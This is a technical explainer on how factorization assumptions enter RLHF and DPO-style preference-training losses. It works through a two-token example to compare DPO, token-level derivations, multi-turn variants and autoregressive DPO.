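# Where factorization assumptions enter alignment training objectives, and what they change

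## The training objective, the preference model and what counts as a factorization assumption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgments of its output. A language model defines a probability distribution over text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. Repeatedly sampling from those probabilities produces a response. People usually judge the finished response, and the mathematics of RLHF mostly treats a response as one object, but the training code works on tokens. Deriving a training loss therefore involves splitting a quantity defined for the whole response into parts. Sometimes probability theory guarantees the split, and the loss stays the same however one writes it. In other cases the split relies on an assumption about people or text that may be false, and making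 that assumption at a different step of the derivation can give a different loss, with a different best model.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, usually by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They then collect human comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, which turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Last, they let the language model generate responses and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to shift it towards responses with higher reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and training penalizes it for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from the first step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports using about 13,000, 33,000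 and 31,000 prompts in the three steps for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Developers now combine RLHF with instruction tuning and with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but RLHF is still the main method for fitting a model to human preferences.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most preference data consist of choices, not scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful. Fitting a reward to choices takes a rule that connects the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂ and a reward r,

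P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Put differently, the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference of the two rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who applied the rule to short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, compare it with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Maximum likelihood then supplies the loss for the reward model: the average, over all comparisons, of −log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the rejected one).

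The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption that is only roughly true. It implies that a labeler almost never errs when the gap in reward is large, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the human answers at random. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model describes how the probability of a preference depends on a difference in reward. It doesn't split anything into parts, so it is not a factorization assumption.

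### The objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, the last step of RLHF maximizes, for each prompt,

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from the policy π.

The KL divergence is the expected value, again under π, of the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the policy and reference agree and positive otherwise. A larger weight β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty because it preserves some randomness in the output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their experiments on style, it also helped define the task, since labelers judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent.

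This problem has an exact solution. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), summed over all responses y.

The solution takes the reference, multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β), and divides by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, solve the definition for the reward:

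r(x,y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Putting this expression in place of r in the objective makes the reference cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the full algebra. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work on control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and adds that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

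A trained model can fall short of the objective's exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model with a known reward by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After two million training episodes, their policies were still well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Their method, DPO, uses this to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

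### A two-token example

An example small enough to check by hand will show how the losses discussed later differ. It has one prompt, and every response is exactly two tokens, each either A or B. The reference is uniform, so each of the four responses has probability 0.25, and β is 1. Real values of β are often far smaller (Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for summarization), but the optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so setting β to 1 loses no generality. The values of exp(reward) for the four responses are 6, 2, 1 and 1.

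| Response | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| AB | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| BB | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The products sum to 2.5, the partition function, and dividing each product by 2.5 gives the last column. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler prefers AA to AB with probability 6/8 = 0.75 and AA to BA with probability 6/7, about 0.86. The labeler is indifferent between BA and BB.

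The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.214 and a KL divergence from the reference of 0.297. Its score is the difference, 0.916, which matches the value of log 2.5 given by the formula for J. The unchanged reference scores 0.621. A policy that always produced AA would earn the highest reward, 1.792, but incur a KL penalty of 1.386, so it would score only 0.405, less than the unchanged reference.

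The token probabilities follow from the response probabilities. The first token is A with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The second token is A with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 if the first was A, and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 if the first was B. No first token has a reward of its own here. The probability of A as the first token is 0.8 because responses that begin with A account for 8 of the total of 10 in the exp(reward) column.

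### Splits that hold for every distribution

Recovering those token probabilities took no new assumption. The chain rule of probability states that the probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given everything before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x,y₁) · π(y₃|x,y₁,y₂) · …

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) extends the chain rule to strings of any length by including the probability of an end-of-string symbol as the last factor. In the example, the chain rule gives AA a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The chain rule is easy to confuse with independence, which is a much stronger claim. The second token is A with overall probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so if the two tokens were independent, AA would have probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 rather than 0.6.

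By the chain rule, any distribution over responses factors into token-by-token conditional probabilities, even an optimum derived without reference to tokens. A real network may fail to represent those probabilities exactly, but the identity still holds. Some of the literature also calls this factorization an "assumption". In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) object that DPO introduces the "autoregressive assumption", meaning generation token by token, only after deriving its loss. They also add a new model of the labels, which is a real assumption.

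The KL divergence splits just as safely. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Taking the expectation under the policy, first over the next token and then over the prefix (the prompt together with the tokens so far), gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ Σ KL(π(·|prefix) ‖ π_ref(·|prefix)) ],

with the sum running over the prefixes of a response that the policy itself generated. In the example the first token contributes 0.193. The second contributes 0.131 after A and nothing after B, where the policy still matches the uniform reference. Weighted by how often the policy produces each first token, the total is 0.193 + 0.8 × 0.131 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.297, the same number as before. This is why the InstructGPT work can describe a penalty at each token and yet write a single log-ratio for the whole response in its formula.

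Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that two versions of the training problem are equivalent if later terms are not discounted (multiplied by a factor below one). The first version treats a whole response as a single action. The second treats each token as an action, applies the KL penalty at every token and gives the reward at the end. According to Lambert, RLHF implementations usually leave discounting out. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, see "an interesting contradiction" in fitting a reward to whole responses and then optimizing token by token. Since optimizing token by token without discounting doesn't change the optimum, the tension concerns how an algorithm learns which tokens deserve credit.

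### Splits that can fail

A factorization assumption is a claim, not guaranteed by probability theory, that a joint quantity splits into separate parts. Three such claims recur in alignment losses: that rewards add up over steps, that judgments are independent, and that the distribution of prefixes stays fixed.

Christiano and colleagues explicitly assume that the chance of preferring a clip depends on the sum of a reward over its time steps, where each term depends only on the current observation and action (or, in Atari, the last four observations). They add in a footnote that leaving out discounting amounts to treating the human as indifferent about when things happen within the clip. Whether such a sum restricts the total reward depends on the inputs to each term, and it imposes no restriction if a term can depend on the entire prefix. Oi and colleagues state as a lemma that every reward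 function has an additive decomposition. One such decomposition gives the last token the reward of the whole response and every other token a reward of zero.

A sum of per-token rewards restricts the total reward when its terms cannot depend on all the earlier tokens. Suppose the reward in the example had to be a score for the first token plus a score for the second that ignored the first. Then exp(reward) for AA times exp(reward) for BB would have to equal the same product for AB and BA, but the two products are 6 × 1 and 2 × 1. With a uniform reference, a reward of that form would also make the two tokens independent under the optimal policy, so the probabilities 0.75 and 0.5 could not differ. Claims that per-token rewards are harmless or unrealistic are therefore hard to assess without knowing whether each term can depend on the earlier tokens.

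The reward-model loss sums over comparisons, which implicitly assumes that the judgments are independent. A log-likelihood is a sum of separate terms only if each label is independent of the others, given the prompt and the responses. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers found these comparisons "very correlated", and when they shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They got better results by keeping the comparisons for a prompt together in one training batch element.

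In the example, suppose a labeler ranks AA, AB and BA, and the loss treats the three resulting comparisons as independent Bradley–Terry choices. This assumption gives a total probability of 1/7 to circular outcomes, such as AA over AB, AB over BA and BA over AA, which no ranking can produce.

Fixing the distribution of prefixes is the hardest of the three to notice, because the formula hardly changes. The per-token split of the KL divergence is exact only when the prefixes come from the current policy. If they come from the reference, which starts with A half the time, the same sum gives 0.193 + 0.5 × 0.131 = 0.258 instead of 0.297. Prefixes from stored data or from an earlier version of the policy raise the same problem. One of the objectives that Brown and colleagues analyze deliberately averages its KL terms over prefixes from the previous policy. For a small enough update the two prefix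 distributions are nearly the same, but the approximation gets worse as the policy moves away from the previous one.

### Where a factorization can enter

Deriving a loss starts with a model of how people label responses and ends with code that updates a network. A factorization assumption can enter this derivation at any of five points.

1. The model of the labels. The Bradley–Terry model normally applies once to each pair of complete responses. Oi and colleagues apply it at every prefix and multiply the results, as though a labeler gave a separate verdict after each token. The treatment of several comparisons or several annotators as independent belongs here too.
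2. The reward. One can leave the preference model alone and restrict the number that goes into it, as Christiano and colleagues do when they sum a reward that sees one step at a time.
3. The optimization problem. Here the split concerns the policy's choices and the KL penalty. Brown and colleagues' passage from one action per response to one action per token is an identity. Holding the prefixes fixed is an assumption.
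4. The substitution of the solved policy. By this point the closed-form optimum has replaced the reward inside the preference model, and all that remains is to write the log-probability of a response as a sum over tokens. DPO splits here, using only the chain rule.
5. The estimator or gradient. The objective is settled, and the question is how to compute it, or its derivative, from samples. Amini and colleagues split the KL divergence by token at this stage and replace each sampled log-ratio with the exact KL divergence for the next token. Their estimator has the same expected value as the ordinary one, and its variance is never higher.

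An identity can be used at any point in the derivation without changing the loss, but the effect of an assumption depends on the operations that follow it. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, as long as both use the same distribution. The Bradley–Terry loss, however, applies log σ to a difference of rewards, and log σ(a + b) is not log σ(a) + log σ(b). Two derivations can therefore use the same per-token terms and arrive at different losses if one adds the terms before applying log σ and the other adds them afterwards. Differentiation can also lead to different results. When the policy determines which prefixes occur, changing the policy changes both the terms in the sum and their weights, so fixing the weights before taking the gradient omits part of it.

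## DPO: derived for whole responses, split into tokens afterwards

The derivation of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) treats each response as a single object and splits it into tokens only to compute the loss. This split introduces no approximation, because by the chain rule the probability of a response is exactly the product of its conditional token probabilities. The derivation is weaker when a tool or a user writes part of the text, or when the network cannot represent the optimal policy.

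### From the reward to the loss

Let y_w be the response the labeler preferred and y_l the one the labeler rejected. By the closed-form optimum, the reward of each is β times its log-ratio under the optimal policy, plus β log Z(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels from the difference that enters the Bradley–Terry model:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log(π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

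The probability of the label is σ of this difference. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues then replace the unknown π_opt with π, the policy being trained. The right-hand side becomes the margin, which is β times the policy-to-reference log-ratio of the preferred response, minus the same quantity for the rejected one. Maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, the average of −log σ(margin) over all comparisons. If a comparison used answers to two different prompts, the difference of the two prompts' partition functions would remain, and nobody can compute that.

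In the two-token example, the log-ratio at the optimum is log(0.6/0.25) = 0.875 for AA and log(0.2/0.25) = −0.223 for AB. The true rewards are 1.792 and 0.693. Each log-ratio is lower than the true reward by log Z = 0.916, so the difference between AA and AB is 1.099 for both the log-ratios and the rewards. The probability that a labeler prefers AA to AB is σ(1.099) = 0.75.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) state in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the closed form requires a reference that gives every response a positive probability and a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution over responses. Real networks don't meet the second condition.

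Tokens enter only now, when the chain rule splits each log-ratio:

margin = β Σ log(π(token|prefix)/π_ref(token|prefix)) over y_w, minus the same sum over y_l.

Both sums are inside log σ. When AA is compared with AB, the first token contributes 0.470 to each response and cancels. The second contributes 0.405 to AA and −0.693 to AB, so the difference is again 1.099.

The position of the sum also determines how training weights the tokens. The gradient of the loss is −β σ(−margin) times the gradient of log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), so all tokens in both responses share one weight, σ(−margin), which shrinks as the policy fits the comparison better. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make the language model degenerate. ADPO, by Oi and colleagues, applies log σ at every prefix, so each prefix has its own weight.

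### The same loss from token rewards

*From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) derives the DPO loss from rewards for single tokens rather than whole responses. Let s be a prefix, a the next token and s′ the prefix with a appended. Each token earns a reward r(s,a), and the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses by the sums of their token rewards. The value V(s) is the highest expected total of reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve from s onwards. A finished response has value zero.

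The Bellman equation, the basic recursion of reinforcement learning, sets the worth of a token equal to its own reward plus the value of the prefix it leads to. The optimal policy weights the reference by the exponential of that worth:

π_opt(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp([r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)]/β).

Here V(s)/β does the job of log Z, making the probabilities at s add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

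r(s,a) = β log(π_opt(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − V(s′).

Now add this up over a whole response. The value of each intermediate prefix appears once with a minus sign, for the token that leads to it, and once with a plus sign, for the token that follows. The sum telescopes, leaving

total reward = β Σ log(π_opt(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(x).

V(x), the value of the prompt alone, equals β log Z(x). It cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the result is the DPO loss.

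The argument requires four conditions. First, the reward must be a sum over tokens, which restricts nothing as long as each term may depend on the whole prefix. Second, both responses must start from the same prompt and run to their end. Third, choosing a token must fully determine the next prefix. Fourth, later tokens must not be discounted. With a discount factor γ, the Bellman equation contains γV(s′) rather than V(s′), so a plain sum of rewards still contains (1 − γ) times the value of every intermediate prefix. Discounting the rewards in the preference model too would make the values telescope again, but it would also weight the log-ratios by 1, γ, γ² and so on, and the objective would no longer be DPO. TDPO, a token-level relative of DPO, must account for normalizing terms that differ between the two responses.

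### Why comparisons do not locate the reward

The two derivations end in the same loss, so we can't tell from DPO how the reward was spread over the tokens. The table shows two ways of spreading it in the example.

| Response | All reward on the last token | Log-ratios of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 + 1.792 = 1.792 | 0.470 + 0.405 = 0.875 |
| AB | 0 + 0.693 = 0.693 | 0.470 − 0.693 = −0.223 |
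| BA | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.916 + 0 = −0.916 |
| BB | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.916 + 0 = −0.916 |

Every total in the last column is 0.916 lower than its neighbor, so both columns predict the same preferences. The columns differ by potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Shaping adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each token, where Φ is any function of the prefix that is zero for finished responses. The additions telescope to −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt, so neither the preferences nor the optimal policy changes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such class of equivalent rewards can be represented by the log-ratios of some policy, so fitting log-ratios loses no generality.

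Shaping does not change the log-ratios, though. It changes r and V, but the changes cancel in a token's advantage, r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s), which measures how much the token changes the outlook. The first A in the example gets 0.470 because responses that begin with A are better on the whole, and it would get 0.470 under any shaping. Labels on whole responses can therefore determine a meaningful score for each token, given β, the reference and enough comparisons.

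Some evidence suggests that trained models learn such scores. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They then put a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary of a job offer. The token log-ratios changed mostly at the two errors. This evidence comes from a handful of hand-picked cases, which the researchers present as qualitative. They also tested whether searching for likely text under the DPO policy works like a search guided by a value function, as it should if the log-ratios encode advantages. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10–15% over plain decoding. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer, and the win rate fell.

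### When a tool or a user writes some of the tokens

*From r to Q\** names web-browsing agents and long conversations as promising uses of DPO, but its proof covers only text that grows by appending the policy's own tokens. In these uses, a search engine or a user also adds tokens, which the policy did not choose and which may be random.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what happens. Before an observation arrives, the policy can act only on the expected value of what comes next. The Bellman equation therefore contains an average over observations, while the recorded conversation contains the one that occurred. Summing as before gives

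total reward = β Σ log-ratios of the policy's actions + V(x) + Σ [V(s′) − E V(s′)],

where the last sum runs over the observations. It measures luck: how much better or worse each observation turned out than the policy could have expected. Two conversations with the same prompt can have different luck, so this term doesn't cancel.

Treating the whole conversation as the response in the DPO loss only appears to avoid the failure, which makes the failure easy to miss. The tool's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference, so they cancel in the ratio and leave the familiar formula. But the closed-form optimum behind that formula multiplies the probability of every conversation by exp(reward/β). Suppose the policy in the example picks only the first token and a tool picks the second by tossing a fair coin. After an A, the closed form would require the tool to return A three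 times as often as B, but the policy has no control over the tool.

The optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.776. DPO, given unlimited comparisons sampled from the reference, converges to 0.762. The error is small here, but other rewards can make DPO favor B when the RLHF objective favors A. Suppose AA is worth 5, AB is worth −1, both responses that begin with B are worth 0, and the tool returns A a quarter of the time. Choosing A then earns 0.5 on average, and the RLHF optimum chooses it with probability 0.62. But A wins only 45% of its comparisons with B, because it usually leads to AB, so DPO chooses it with probability 0.45.

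Xiong and colleagues apply their loss to math problems in which the model writes code and an interpreter runs it. The code determines the output, so the luck term is zero and the loss is valid. In practice, the loss differs from ordinary DPO by leaving the interpreter's tokens out of the sum, because the policy should not be rewarded or penalized for them. (The published formula puts the rejected trajectory before the preferred one inside log σ, which reverses the order given by the derivation, so minimizing it as printed would favor the rejected answer.) Iterative training of this kind raised a fine-tuned Gemma-1.1 7B model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. Those gains are over supervised fine-tuning, so they show that the whole recipe works but don't isolate the effect of the loss.

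Xiong and colleagues state that their loss is biased for conversations with people. They propose training a separate network to estimate the values and subtracting the estimated luck inside log σ, but leave this to future work. The change would remove much of DPO's simplicity. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) instead uses an algorithm called MTPO, which estimates how strongly people would prefer the outcomes of continuing from a given point and improves the policy at each point separately.

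In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the difficulty to the partition function, which they argue depends on the state (the history so far) at each step and so cannot cancel over several turns. In deterministic environments, however, these terms do cancel, because they telescope. Their method, DMPO, replaces the usual KL penalty with one on the occupancy measure, the distribution of state–action pairs that a policy visits, so a single constant normalizes the whole distribution. Trajectories of different lengths contain different numbers of copies of that constant, so Shi and colleagues also divide each trajectory's reward by a measure of its length. The final loss multiplies the log-ratio at step t of a T-step trajectory by γ^t(1 − γ^(T−t))/(1 − γ^T), which gives early steps more weight.

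Both changes add assumptions. Dividing by length changes the Bradley–Terry model so that it assumes people compare something like average reward instead of total reward. The closed form for the occupancy measure is often one that no policy can achieve. In the two-token example, with the reward on the last token and γ close to 1, it assigns one seventh of all visits to choosing A first and four sevenths to the choices that follow an A. No policy can produce these proportions, because every response that begins with A contributes one visit of each kind. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call DMPO a good approximation, arguing that "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective" in dynamic multi-turn settings.

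In experiments with noisy rejected trajectories, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two 7B models and three simulated environments. Most gaps were small, such as 0.666 against 0.641 on the shopping task WebShop with Llama 2. On familiar household tasks, DPO was ahead with both models, by 0.474 to 0.433 for Llama 2. DPO's performance also fell faster than DMPO's as the rejected trajectories got longer. Length normalization and down-weighting the late steps, where the noise was, could explain this at least as well as the occupancy argument does, and the experiments don't separate the three explanations.

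### Must the optimal policy prefer the chosen response?

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that DPO makes another hidden assumption. They argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair in the data. This condition can easily fail when the reference model strongly favors the rejected response, because the KL penalty preserves part of that bias.

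The derivation does not need this assumption, as changing the reference in the example shows. If the reference gives AA a probability of 0.05, AB 0.45, and each of the others 0.25, and the rewards stay the same, the optimum raises AA to 0.18 and AB to 0.53. AB is still three times as likely as AA, although labelers prefer AA three times out of four. The margin is log(1/3) − log(1/9) = log 3, and σ(log 3) = 0.75, so the substitution still gives the right label probability. It requires only that the odds of AA over AB be higher under the optimum than under the reference. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra holds without the assumption, and say that the assumption concerns the equivalence of the two objectives.

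That narrower claim doesn't hold either. Yang and colleagues argue that −log σ always falls as the margin grows, so DPO pushes the margin towards infinity while the RLHF optimum stays finite. This is true only when all the labels for a pair agree. If a quarter of them favor AB, the loss on those labels rises with the margin, and the total loss is lowest at a margin of log 3. When the labels are unanimous, the margin diverges whichever response the reference favors. Hu and colleagues show that when each prompt has two responses and one label, the minimizer of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference for any β. A sufficiently flexible reward model fitted to the same labels would also diverge. The divergence comes from having too few labels per pair, and the condition that Yang and colleagues state does not determine when it occurs.

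Without their condition, neither DPO nor RLHF guarantees that a well-trained policy will rank the chosen response first. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The log-probability gap between the two responses had a standard deviation of about 47 under the reference model, against an average reward correction of 0.2. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, so much of that spread probably reflects length rather than a preference for bad answers. Large gaps still make reversals slow. By the time DPO has closed a gap of 47 at β = 0.1, the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to below 0.01.

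The proposed alternative, CPO, adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards ranking the preferred response first. In the loss, this becomes an extra margin proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x). For responses of several hundred tokens, these reciprocals are so large that the formula must be rescaled before use. In the reported experiments, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark and DPO won 28.9%. CPO's lead grew when Yang and colleagues degraded the reference by training it on rejected responses. With 20% of the data used this way, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. These results are a reason to choose a different objective when the reference is poor, but they don't show a gap in DPO's derivation.

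### When the network cannot represent the optimum

The assumption of an unrestricted policy is more serious. Hu and colleagues prove that once a constraint limits the policy, the DPO loss and the RLHF objective can have different best policies, even with the true reward. They checked this on a problem with three responses by adding the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two solutions coincided without the penalty and moved further apart as it increased. Early stopping and limited capacity are also constraints, so every practical run is constrained to some degree.

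Each policy that the network can represent implies a reward, equal to β times its log-ratio. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) explains that if the true reward is not among these, DPO instead selects the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true preferences. Closeness is measured by a KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often that pair occurs in the data, so the result depends on which comparisons were collected. This happens in the tool example above, because no policy can imply a reward that depends on the tool's coin toss.

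Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference, and a policy with a single parameter θ that assigns them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers the second's. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first and the third. Labelers mostly prefer the first, so DPO increases θ. With β = 1, θ ends up near 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best response's probability has fallen from 0.33 to 0.09, and the expected reward from 1 to 0.85. The RLHF optimum within the same one-parameter family has θ near −1, which gives the best response a probability of 0.67 and an expected reward of 1.42. DPO lowers the expected reward here even with unlimited, correctly labeled data and exact optimization. If most comparisons were between the first two responses, DPO would decrease θ, as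 RLHF does.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds a free offset to the implied reward of each response in the data. A penalty steers the offsets towards directions that would not change the RLHF solution, so they can absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. This justification holds for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, compared with 25.4% before training with either. Because the offsets could also fit noise in the labels, the gap between AuxDPO and DPO does not measure how much misspecification harms DPO in practice.

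## Splitting the preference model by prefix before deriving the loss

Autoregressive DPO (ADPO), published by Oi and colleagues in February 2026, splits responses into tokens at the start of the derivation, as part of the model of how people label responses, whereas DPO does so only at the last step. ADPO's loss looks almost the same as DPO's, but it counts each human judgment many times. ADPO beat DPO in every main experiment, though some or all of that gain could come from a weaker pull towards the reference policy.

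### From prefix rewards to the loss

ADPO assigns a reward r\*(x, y≤i) to every prefix of a response, where y≤i stands for the first i tokens. These rewards determine the optimal policy one token at a time: at each prefix, it multiplies the reference's next-token probabilities by exp(r\*/β) and rescales them to add up to one. They also determine the preferences. ADPO lines up the two responses position by position, applies the Bradley–Terry model to each pair of prefixes, and multiplies the results:

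P(y_w preferred to y_l) = Π σ(r\*(x, first i tokens of y_w) − r\*(x, first i tokens of y_l)), multiplied over all positions i.

As in DPO, the policy's log-ratios then replace the rewards. (Each prefix has its own partition function, which ADPO absorbs into the reward.) Write d_i for the margin of step i, which is β times the log-ratio of the i-th token of y_w minus the same quantity for y_l. The two losses for one comparison are

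DPO loss = −log σ(Σ d_i)

ADPO loss = −Σ log σ(d_i).

The new loss looks the same as DPO's except that the sum is outside log σ. This difference comes from the product of comparisons. Given the chain rule, DPO had no inconsistency to repair, although Oi and colleagues present the new loss as repairing one.

Deriving ADPO's loss takes more than assuming that rewards add up over tokens. One must also assume that the labeler makes a separate, independent choice at every position and that the preferred response wins all of them. *TIS-DPO* (2024) also writes the reward of a response as a sum of token rewards, but it puts the total into a single Bradley–Terry comparison, so the sum stays inside σ. Oi and colleagues themselves say token-level reward models are hard to train partly because it is unrealistic to ask users to evaluate tokens in incomplete responses. They argue that DPO avoids this problem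 because it needs no explicit reward model, but the ADPO loss is still the likelihood of position-by-position judgments that no labeler made.

Comparing tokens by position is also a problem because, once two responses diverge, their fiftieth tokens may have nothing to do with each other. Adding a polite opening sentence to one response would shift every later comparison, even if the rest of the text stayed the same.

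### Token length and feedback length

ADPO can make fewer than one comparison per token. Oi and colleagues distinguish a response's token length, the number of tokens in it, from its feedback length, the number of units the preference model compares. DPO always has a feedback length of one. Between these two extremes, ADPO can cut a response into segments, sum the log-ratios within each segment, apply log σ to the difference between paired segments, and sum the results.

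They test two ways of cutting the responses into segments. The "static" version uses windows of a fixed number of tokens and pads the shorter response with end-of-sequence tokens, so the end of the longer response is compared only with padding. The "adaptive" version cuts both responses into the same number of segments, m, of roughly equal size, so their beginnings and ends line up whatever their lengths. Setting m = 1 gives DPO.

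The definition requires every segment to contain at least one token, but the published formula for the adaptive version produces empty segments whenever a response has fewer than m tokens. This probably happens often with m = 256 or 512 on grade-school math problems, whose worked answers are usually short. When both paired segments are empty, the step margin is zero and the comparison adds only a constant to the loss, so fewer than m comparisons may affect training.

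In these experiments, the developer chooses the "feedback length", which sets how many times the loss counts each pair's label. The name suggests a property of the data, such as the number of judgments a labeler gave, but the data contain only one label per pair.

### How ADPO differs from DPO on one comparison

An exact identity links the two losses. It follows by direct calculation from the formulas above. For any number d, σ(d) equals exp(d) · σ(−d). Multiplying this over the steps gives

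Π σ(d_i) = exp(Σ d_i) · Π σ(−d_i),

and therefore

σ(Σ d_i) = Π σ(d_i) / [Π σ(d_i) + Π σ(−d_i)].

Taking logs,

ADPO loss = DPO loss − log[Π σ(d_i) + Π σ(−d_i)].

The quantity in square brackets is the probability that all the comparisons, made independently, favor the same response. The added term is never negative.

In the two-token example, AA and BB have first-token log-ratios of 0.470 and −0.916 under the optimal policy, so the first-step margin is 1.386, or log 4. Their second-token log-ratios are 0.405 and 0, so the second-step margin is log 1.5. The Bradley–Terry model then gives AA a preference probability of 0.8 at the first step and 0.6 at the second.

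| First step favors | Second step favors | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AA | AA | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| BB | BB | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| AA | BB | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| BB | AA | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

A labeler who reads both responses picks either AA or BB, so the probabilities of those two labels should add up to one. ADPO gives them 0.48 and 0.08, and assigns the remaining 0.44 to cases where the steps disagree, which can never appear in the data. Excluding those cases means dividing 0.48 by 0.56, the total for AA and BB, which gives 6/7, the same probability as DPO. So if the labeler did judge each step independently and the dataset kept only the unanimous verdicts, the correct likelihood would be DPO's.

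The missing probability depends on the policy, so omitting it changes the gradient. It is also very small for long responses. When training starts, the policy equals the reference and every margin is zero, so the probability that 256 comparisons all agree is about 10⁻⁷⁷.

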